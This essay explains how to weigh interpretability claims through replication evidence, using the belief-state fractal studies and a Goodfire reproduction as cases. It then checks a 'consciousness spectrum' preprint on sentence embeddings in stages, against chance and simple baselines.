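Even a complete rerun of an experiment doesn't settle whether the paper's claim is right. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* recommends reimplementing the experiment from the paper's description, then asking whether the effect is specific to one model family and whether the authors implemented their baseline properly. It also warns that a failed replication is as doubtful as the original paper, because the replicator may have made the mistake. A failure counts for more when the replicator has consulted the authors and found out why the results differ.

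### Nobody has counted

The 10% in the example is an assumed figure, because nobody appears to have systematically counted how often interpretability findings replicate.

The most relevant evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the 30 projects they examined. But AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, and a "failure" could be as minor as redundant code. The checking agent also reviewed each project three times, and an item had to pass every time. The figure shows that research code is often messy, but it is weak evidence of how many claims are false.

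Other recent counts measure different things. *RECLAIM* (2026) had four AI agents try to reproduce claims from 100 machine-learning papers. One agent succeeded on 27 papers and another on 10 of the same 100, so at least 17 of the second agent's failures must be due to the agent. *Mechanist* (2026) had AI systems test 16 interpretability claims, but scored how reliably the systems worked. *Position* (2026) checked whether ten interpretability papers disclosed the assumptions behind their causal claims, but did not repeat the experiments.

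Replication groups may not supply the missing replication rate either. The team planned in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* would favour influential papers and those that seem unlikely to hold up, so its success rate wouldn't apply to ordinary preprints. Its founder expects most replications to find nothing worse than very minor issues. Until someone replicates a random sample, readers should try several priors and see whether their decision changes.

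### Citations, prizes and silence

Citations are a poor substitute for replication because most citing papers would read the same if the finding were false. Many papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis, for example, assume it without testing it. A citation is stronger evidence when the citing paper's experiment would have failed if the finding were false.

A prize shows that a few specialists admired a paper, usually without rerunning it. An author's good record is a fair reason for a higher prior, but its effect is limited. Doubling the prior from 10% to 20% raises confidence in the positive result from 18% to 33%, while the outsider's check raised it to 50%.

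Even forecasts designed to predict replication are weak. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, automated confidence scores for claims from other fields overlapped heavily between claims that replicated and claims that didn't.

Nearly all new papers lack replications, so the absence of any published check is no reason to trust a three-week-old preprint or to set it aside. Suppose that within six months outsiders publish a failed check of 4% of false findings and 0.5% of true ones. If no failed check of a finding appears in that time, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 0.995/0.96, which raises its probability from 18% to 19%. For an old finding that many people have tried to use, the failure rates might be 60% and 5%, and the absence of a published failure would raise the probability from 18% to 35%.

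### A fractal predicted in advance

The fractal has one of the better replication records in the field. Shai and colleagues started from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a running estimate, called a belief state, of the machine's current state.

In one simple example, the machine repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the observer sees a 0. The fixed 0 is twice as likely to be its source as the random digit, which is 0 only half the time. The next token is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 0 follows, the first must have been the random digit, and the next token is certain to be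 1.

In general, let $\eta$ be the row of probabilities for the hidden states, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

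With three hidden states, every belief about them is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The team theorized that a network trained to predict tokens would have to track these beliefs, so the same fractal should appear in its activations.

They trained a small transformer on Mess3 tokens alone and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final activations to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared. Since a linear map can sometimes force data into a shape, they also fitted it on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%, with much the same result. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. Earlier in training, the pattern was much cruder.

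When the result first appeared on the forum, one commenter called the fractal largely an artefact of the plotting, but withdrew the claim after learning that the plot used only a linear projection. Another raised a better objection. In Mess3, the next-token probabilities are a reversible linear function of the beliefs, so a network that tracked only the next token would produce the same picture.

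The full paper includes a process that separates the two explanations. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). In a later review of the forum version, Shai regretted leaving this experiment out.

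This time, however, the beliefs weren't in the final layer, and the team recovered them by joining the activations of all layers. They explain that before a network produces its output, it can drop distinctions that no longer affect the next token. That explanation is reasonable, but the theory hadn't specified a layer, so the team had some freedom in where to look.

### The fractal's later record

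Farrugia-Roberts, at Oxford, used a separate code base to train 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as many steps as the original. The fractal became sharper, and the linear map's error fell steadily along with the token prediction error.

In a single run 100 times as long as the original, the map's error stopped falling between 10 million and 100 million steps, then rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't compute the ideal beliefs exactly and may settle on a nearby approximation. The main finding still holds, but the claim that the network represents ideal beliefs is only approximately true.

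The original researchers had also begun to revise the theory. In a workshop paper, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues reported that intermediate layers contain fractals related to but distinct from the ideal one. Their follow-up, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), changed the equations to allow for the limits of attention and used them to predict details such as the attention pattern. This kind of revision can make a failing theory fit the data, so its value depends on the new predictions.

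In September 2026, Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested whether large models do the same. Their paper, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, covers six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, in the form "F Q V F Q", with no further training. They used 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the language models' training data.

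Linear probes recovered the beliefs from held-out positions with a best $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Shuffled and random beliefs scored very low. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation that encoded the belief, the model's predictions moved toward those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not produce this shift.

The high $R^2$ values make the result look stronger than it is. For three of the four families of processes, probes also scored surprisingly well when the letters came in a completely random order, because activations retain the last few letters and those largely determine the belief. The *extra* accuracy on sequences from the full process is better evidence. It appeared in most cases and tended to be larger where the theory predicted a larger gap.

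Balcells and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They selected processes that the models could already predict well, and the shift in predictions could come entirely from the part of the belief that fixes the next-token probabilities. They therefore steered along a direction that leaves those probabilities unchanged, and could still read the altered belief in other layers. It is still unclear whether this extra information affects the model's predictions of later tokens.

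None of the results above involve ordinary prose. Levinson searched for similar shapes in Gemma 2 9B as it processed web text, and found 13 candidate groups of sparse-autoencoder features. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed that test. But if the candidates were no more likely to pass than the random groups, all five passes would still fall among the 13 candidates about 29% of the time. Steering scores for the random groups also overlapped with those for most of the candidates. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

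### A reproduction with one mismatch

*The Shape of Beliefs*, a 2026 paper by Sarfati and colleagues at Goodfire, makes a related claim about a different kind of belief. Llama 3.2 1B continues a long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. As the mean of those numbers changes, the model's activations move along a curved path. Steering along that path shifts the mean of the numbers the model generates and barely changes their spread, whereas steering in a straight line also widens the spread.

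In May 2026, a researcher with a background in neuroscience posted an independent reimplementation on a forum. It reproduced the curves, the model's adjustment when the numbers switched to a new distribution partway through, and the advantage of curved steering. It also reproduced the negative result that separate curves for the mean and the spread don't simply add together.

One set of numbers did not match in the reproduction. Sarfati and colleagues had trained probes for particular values of the mean and reported how well they could construct the probes for values in between, but the reproduction got much lower similarities. The gap remained when the researcher tried other layers, other kinds of probe, all four interpolation methods in the paper, and the original team's released code. The researcher suspects that the public code is missing a step.

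The reproduction also changed the interpretation of a result it had matched. In the paper, the number of dimensions the probes span rises through the network and then drops sharply at the last layer. The drop appeared again with the probes' original training method, but with another standard method the number was low at every layer, so the pattern comes at least partly from how the probes are trained.

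A reader can therefore rely more confidently on the curves and the steering, but should not rely on the interpolation figures. All of this evidence comes from the same small model and task, so it doesn't show whether other models have such curves.

### What set the belief-state case apart

The most important difference is that Shai and colleagues could calculate the shape before they looked for it. The equations fix the position of every input in the triangle, so a network could fail the test in thousands of places. By contrast, any set of vectors would have formed the polytopes in the dispute over hierarchical concepts. A false theory would rarely pass a test this strict, although the results on Mess3 alone couldn't show whether the network represented beliefs or only next-token predictions.

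The theory also applies to any hidden Markov model, so researchers can keep inventing processes and calculating what should appear. Balcells and colleagues did this 30 times. A claim about a calmness direction doesn't yield exact predictions like these, because nobody can calculate where a message should fall along that direction.

The replication record is less independent than it looks. Shai and Paul Riechers, who founded Simplex to pursue this theory, co-wrote both the Piotrowski and Balcells papers, and Simplex supported Levinson's work. Farrugia-Roberts provides the clearest outside test, but it covers only small transformers trained on Mess3.

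The small-model result is reliable enough for researchers to build on. The result for large models is well controlled but still needs replication by people outside Simplex. They could start from the released code, but a stronger test would use new processes, include some that the models predict badly, and choose the layer and the passing score before looking at any activations.

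## What happens when the checks are applied to one real preprint?

Zhao's June 2026 preprint on a "consciousness spectrum" in sentence embeddings is a good test case because its title mentions consciousness and its abstract mentions alignment, while its evidence consists of probes, plots and walks through a graph. Applying every check in full would take weeks, and few preprints deserve that, so it is better to work in stages and stop when more checking would not change the decision.

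### Ten minutes, one hour, one day

Keshav (2016), in *How to Read a Paper*, recommends reading a paper in up to three passes. The first takes five to ten minutes and covers the title, abstract, introduction, headings and conclusions. The second takes up to an hour and covers the figures and the main argument. In the third, the reader mentally re-creates the work and challenges every assumption.

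A reader judging claims about geometry is better off spending the hour working out what chance would produce. The last stage should be an experiment, because nobody can determine a baseline's score by reasoning alone.

| Stage | Questions | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | What is the main claim, and at which of the five levels? Which models, and how many texts? Does any experiment reach the level the reader needs? | No experiment reaches that level, or the claim wouldn't matter even if true |
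| One hour | What would random data, shuffled labels or the procedure's own rules give for each headline number? Do the figures agree with one another? Which simple baseline is missing? | Chance or the procedure explains the numbers that matter, or no planned work depends on the rest |
| One day | Does the cheapest plausible baseline do as well? Does the result hold on new texts? | A baseline explains the result; if none does, plan a replication |

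The last step takes a day and is worthwhile only for readers with a project that it might stop. A 26-week project takes 130 working days, so the check saves time on average if it has more than a 1 in 130 chance of stopping a project that would have failed.

### Ten minutes with the preprint

Zhao defined seven tiers, drawing on contemplative traditions, philosophy and psychology. From lowest to highest, they are Collapse, Striving, Conflict, Activation, Growth, Clarity and Unity. Each short English sentence in the dataset has a tier and a score between −5 and 5. "I feel worthless no matter what I do" belongs to Collapse and scores −4.80. "I am comfortable saying I don't know" belongs to Growth (0.96), and "The Tao flows through all opposites" to Unity (4.50).

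Zhao ran the sentences through four sentence-embedding models: BGE, MPNet, MiniLM and Qwen3-Embedding. According to the abstract, sentences from similar tiers cluster together, the top and bottom tiers form stable regions, and the middle tiers form a "transition corridor" between them.

These claims belong to the first two levels, that information is decodable and that it has a shape. Zhao calls the taxonomy hypothesised, names the small dataset as the main limitation, and does not claim that any model has experiences. Zhao is also careful to say that the walks through the graph aren't meant to imitate how a language model works. The four models don't write replies, so they can't use the spectrum when writing them.

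"Consciousness" here describes the sentences, not the models. A companion study, *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025), uses the same seven tiers but calls them "states of mind", and the change of name affects none of the experiments. The alignment claim could also be removed without affecting them, since Zhao suggests uses in evaluating and guiding models but doesn't test any.

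Someone who studies how models arrange language about feelings has reason to spend an hour reading this preprint, but a reader looking for evidence about machine consciousness or a working safety monitor does not.

### What the probes and neighbours show

The tiers are clearly decodable. Linear probes predict the scores of held-out sentences with an $R^2$ between 0.64 (MiniLM) and 0.78 (BGE). For BGE, the typical error is about 1.35 points on the ten-point scale. In a companion study, Zhao also shuffled the labels 200 times. No shuffle did as well as the real labels in any model, so the p-value is 1/201, the smallest possible with 200 shuffles. Zhao also reports an $R^2$ of 0.78 for one layer of a chat model, Qwen2.5 3B, but chose that layer partly because it fitted the annotations well.

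But a high $R^2$ doesn't show that the tiers lie in order. With hundreds of dimensions, a probe can generally match seven clusters to any seven scores. A probe would also do well if the tiers were seven topics such as cooking, football and tax law, with scores from −4.5 to 4.2 assigned in an arbitrary order.

The neighbour graph gives better evidence of order. Zhao linked each sentence to its $k$ nearest neighbours and counted how many tiers apart the linked sentences were. With seven equal tiers and random labels, 1 link in 7 would stay within a tier. There are 21 pairs of different tiers, of which 6 are adjacent, 5 are two apart and 10 are farther apart. For BGE with $k = 30$, the comparison looks like this:

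| Tiers apart | Share of all links | Expected by chance | Share of links between different tiers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 14% | | |
| 1 | 26% | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| 2 | 17% | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| 3 or more | 13% | 41% | 23% | 48% |

Tiers of unequal size would change the chance figures, but probably not by enough to matter. If one tier held 30% of the sentences and the others shared the rest evenly, the 14% would rise to 17%. One tier would have to hold about 65% of the sentences to raise it to 44%. The 29% is more sensitive, and would rise to about 35% if Conflict and Activation each held a quarter of the sentences and the other five tiers a tenth each.

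The sentences cluster by tier, and neighbouring tiers are closer together than distant ones. The order is weaker in the other models. Adjacent tiers account for 45% of the links between different tiers in Qwen3-Embedding, 41% in MPNet and 38% in MiniLM.

### Paraphrases in the dataset

The example sentences in the appendix show a problem with both results. Four Growth sentences are about admitting ignorance: "I don't make things up when I don't know the answer", "I am comfortable saying I don't know", "I allow not knowing, without creating false answers" and "I avoid hallucinating when I'm uncertain". All four score 0.96 or 0.97.

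Zhao split the data at random, with 80% for training, so a sentence with three close paraphrases has at least one of them in the training set 99% of the time ($1 - 0.2^3$). The probe can succeed by recognising the paraphrase, and shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this problem. Paraphrases also tend to be one another's nearest neighbours, which raises the share of links within a tier.

### Removing the score direction

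Zhao also removed the direction the probe had learned and trained a new probe on what remained. For BGE, $R^2$ fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while removing a direction learned from shuffled scores did not change $R^2$.

We should expect roughly this drop for any property a linear probe can read, because the procedure removes the direction that best predicts the property. The size of the drop also varies. In Zhao's companion study, BGE starts from almost the same $R^2$ (0.79) but falls to 0.50. A direction learned from shuffled scores is a weak control because it is mostly unrelated to the text. Removing the direction for another readable property, such as sentence length, would be a better control. If that left $R^2$ unchanged, the drop would at least be specific to the scores.

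### Why the stretch is above 1

The preprint's evidence for a curved manifold is a ratio that Zhao calls stretch. It divides the length of the shortest path between two sentences through the graph by the straight-line distance between them:

$$\text{stretch}(i,j) = \frac{d_{\text{graph}}(i,j)}{\|x_i - x_j\|}$$

With $k = 30$, the average is between 1.82 and 1.85 in all four models. The preprint interprets values above 1 to mean that distances within the manifold are longer than those in the surrounding space.

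If the path length is the sum of the lengths of its links, the stretch can never be below 1, because a detour is never shorter than a straight line. If the path length is the number of links, values below 1 are possible but rare. Zhao scaled all embeddings to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. A path between sentences that aren't neighbours has at least two links, so their stretch is at least 2/2 = 1. Only direct neighbours more than 1 apart could have a stretch below 1.

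Random points would also have a high stretch. If 636 vectors of length 1 point in random directions in BGE's 1,024 dimensions, nearly every pair is about 1.4 apart, including near neighbours. A path between two unlinked points usually takes two or three links of nearly that length, so it is two or three times as long as the straight line. With $k = 30$, the average stretch is roughly 2, close to the figures in Zhao's data.

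The preprint also reports lower stretch within tiers than between distant tiers. This follows from the neighbour counts already described, because linked sentences have the lowest stretch and often share a tier.

Counting links would also give a poor guide to the shape of the data. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012) proves that, in large samples, paths with the fewest links tend to pass through sparsely populated regions and make long detours around crowded ones.

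### How many paths stay inside a tier

Zhao's evidence for stable regions is containment, the average share of a shortest path that stays inside a tier when both ends are in that tier. For BGE with $k = 30$, containment ranges from 0.78 for Growth to 0.95 for Collapse and Unity.

These numbers look high partly because the ends of the path seem to count. Take a path with one sentence in the middle. Two of its three sentences are in the tier by definition, so even if the middle one came from a random tier, the average would be

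$$\frac{2 + 1/7}{3} \approx 0.71$$

The published figures fit this way of counting. In Growth, 34.5% of paths stay entirely inside the tier. If the other paths have two of their three sentences inside, the average share inside is $0.345 + 0.655 \times 2/3 = 0.78$, which matches the reported value.

The share of paths that stay entirely inside is more informative. Random labels would give roughly 20% if we count pairs with a direct link. Collapse and Unity are far above that, at 85% and 84%, so the claim that they are cohesive holds up. Growth is only modestly above 20%.

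### Walks that have to arrive

The most striking claim is that someone can travel from despair to unity through the graph. Zhao tested this with guided and unguided walks, all starting in the three lowest tiers.

A guided walk moves only to neighbours whose predicted score is higher, apart from a small tolerance, and stops when there are none. Between 78% and 100% of these walks ended in Unity, depending on the model and the number of neighbours, $k$. But a walk that can only climb will usually end near the top. If neighbours' scores were unrelated, a sentence at the bottom edge of the top tier would lack a higher-scoring neighbour about 1% of the time with 30 neighbours, since $(6/7)^{30} \approx 0.01$, and about 10% of the time with 15. With BGE, more walks also reached Unity when there were more neighbours, 100% for $k = 30$ compared with 78% for $k = 15$.

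The guided walks also pass through the middle tiers partly by design. If $\Delta$ is the rise in predicted score, the rule rewards each step by

$$\lambda_\Delta\Delta - \lambda_{\text{jump}}\Delta^2$$

plus a term for similarity. The reward is highest at $\Delta = \lambda_\Delta/(2\lambda_{\text{jump}})$, so the rule favours moderate steps over a leap to the top. Zhao acknowledges this bias and added the unguided walks to deal with it.

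An unguided walk ignores the scores and moves to the most similar neighbour it hasn't visited, stopping when it reaches Unity or a step limit. Every walk reached Unity, but this is no evidence of a route upward. With shuffled labels, each new sentence would have a 1 in 7 chance of being in Unity, so a walk would arrive after about 7 steps on average and almost always within 48. The average lengths of the actual walks, 48.5 steps for BGE and 55.4 for Qwen, do confirm that Unity is far from the lowest tiers.

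On the way to Unity, 98.5% of BGE's walks passed through Activation. With shuffled labels, the figure would be about 50%, because a walk would be equally likely to meet Activation or Unity first. The gap makes the corridor look more convincing than it should, because the comparison doesn't account for the length of the real walks. If 47 sentences were drawn at random from the six tiers below Unity, the chance that none was from Activation would be $(5/6)^{47}$, or about 0.02%. So almost any long walk will include at least one sentence from a middle tier such as Activation.

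Tiers that form tight clusters in no particular order could produce the same result. If every walk visits the clusters in the same sequence, the share that passes through Activation before Unity is either 0% or 100%, and swapping the two names changes one figure to the other. A team could test this by keeping the clusters and reassigning the seven tier names in all 5,040 possible orders, but Zhao didn't. The corridor hypothesis also came from plots of the same data, so the walks weren't an independent test of it.

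### Counting "I"

The preprint has no word-count or sentiment baseline. A reader can make a start on the first by hand, because the appendix prints five example paths containing 110 different sentences. Counting the sentences with "I", "me" or "my" gives this result:

| Tier | Sentences | With "I", "me" or "my" |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, Striving and Conflict | 34 | 33 (97%) |
| Activation | 16 | 13 (81%) |
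| Growth | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| Clarity | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Unity | 29 | 4 (14%) |

Sorting the sentences from the three lowest tiers and Unity by these words alone gets 58 of 63 right, or 92%. The sentences come from example paths, not a random sample, so the full dataset may show a weaker pattern. The pattern may also be part of what Zhao means by the spectrum, which runs from self-focused states to ones in which the self dissolves. But a model could reproduce much of the order just by detecting whether a sentence is about the speaker.

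Zhao's companion study does include a word-count baseline, which has an $R^2$ of 0.44, compared with 0.79 for BGE. At face value, BGE explains 62% of the variation that word counts leave unexplained. There are two reasons to doubt the size of that gap.

One is that the word counts seem to come from different data. Since $R^2 = 1 - \text{MSE}/\text{Var}$, where MSE is the average squared error, the variance of the scores is

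$$\text{Var} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{1 - R^2}$$

This gives about 8.4 for all five models in the companion study and all four in the June preprint, which suggests that both used the same 636 sentences. The word-count row gives 9.5, and different random splits of the same sentences are unlikely to produce such a large difference.

The other reason is that the baseline left out the word "I", one of the most revealing words in the dataset, unless Zhao changed a default setting. The settings listed for the word count match those of scikit-learn, a popular software library that ignores one-letter words by default.

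### Sentiment

The scores run from worthlessness to bliss, so a simple measure of how positive a sentence is might predict them well. Claude's emotion vectors differ mainly in pleasantness, and Goodfire's *Stories in Space* cites similar findings for language models more generally.

That doesn't settle the matter for these embedding models. Two of the tests in *MTEB* (2022), a collection of benchmarks for embedding models, involve classifying Amazon and film reviews as positive or negative. MPNet classified only 67% of the Amazon reviews and 71% of the film reviews correctly, according to *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023). A sentiment baseline could turn out strong or weak, so it is worth running one.

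The choice of sentiment tool matters too. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) tested VADER, which adds up the emotional values of words, on short stories that convey an emotion without naming it. The median score was negative for stories about amazement and slightly positive for stories about rage, because VADER responded to words like "block" and "died". If VADER did badly on Zhao's sentences, we would learn little about the spectrum. A language model trained to classify emotions would be a fairer comparison.

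The best sentences for this test are those that the taxonomy and a sentiment measure would rank differently. "The concept is clear, I get it!" scores 2.63 as Clarity and "It feels good to be part of something that helps others grow" scores 1.20 as Growth, but a sentiment measure would probably score the second sentence higher.

### The one-day experiment

The experiment needs the full dataset with its scores. The models are small enough to run on a personal computer.

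1. **Split the data fairly.** Keep each group of paraphrases on one side of the split.
2. **Run the baselines.** On the same splits, fit the same kind of probe to sentence length and pronouns, to word counts that include "I", to sentiment scores from both kinds of tool, and to embeddings from a copy of MiniLM with random weights. Then combine the simple measures in one probe and see how much the real embeddings add.
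3. **Test the order.** Reassign the tier names in all 5,040 orders and recalculate the share of links between adjacent tiers. Reversing the order gives the same share, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/5,040, or 0.0004. Repeat the unguided walks with the same reassignments.
4. **Use new sentences.** Ask someone who has seen the tier definitions, but not the dataset, to write ten sentences per tier. Half should break the usual pattern, with "I" in Unity sentences and no "I" in Collapse sentences, such as "Nothing here will ever get better". Add some meaningless strings of spiritual words, such as "Stillness is the sacred pulse of wholeness". If the probe gives these high scores, it is responding to a style of writing.

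Keeman's stories provide a further test. In one, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the same man sees that the fund has grown by four percent. Both are in the third person, so the word "I" can't distinguish them. There are 96 such pairs for rage, terror, grief and loathing, and Zhao's direction should give the emotional story in each pair the lower score. Guessing would get 60 or more pairs right only about 1% of the time.

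The team should set the passing marks before it starts. Reasonable marks would be a gain of at least 0.10 in $R^2$ over the combined baselines, a place in the top 1% of the 5,040 orders, and 60 of the 96 pairs. A gain of 0.10 is about three times the variation Zhao found between random splits.

| Result | What it would mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The simple baselines come within 0.10 of the embeddings | Tone, pronouns and vocabulary may account for most of the spectrum | Set the spectrum claim aside |
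| The embeddings do better, but many other orders of the tiers fit as well | The models separate seven kinds of sentence without ranking them | Note the clusters and drop the ordering |
| The embeddings and the order pass, but the new texts fail | The finding depends on how Zhao wrote the sentences | Note it and wait for a broader dataset |
| Everything passes | The models represent an ordering of states of mind that simple measures miss | Replicate with other writers, raters and chat models |

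Even the last result would concern descriptions of states of mind, not the state of any model.

### The decision

For most readers, the right decision is to note the preprint and move on. The clusters are real and the partial order is worth remembering, but the stretch and the walks add almost nothing to the neighbour counts, and a simple baseline could still explain much of what remains. Reading the paper more closely wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in it.

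The note might read: "Four embedding models group sentences by seven author-defined tiers, with moderate order between tiers. The grouping has not yet been tested against sentiment, pronouns or a split that separates paraphrases. The results provide no evidence about experience." A team that plans to build on the spectrum, for example to track distress in conversations, should run the one-day experiment first.
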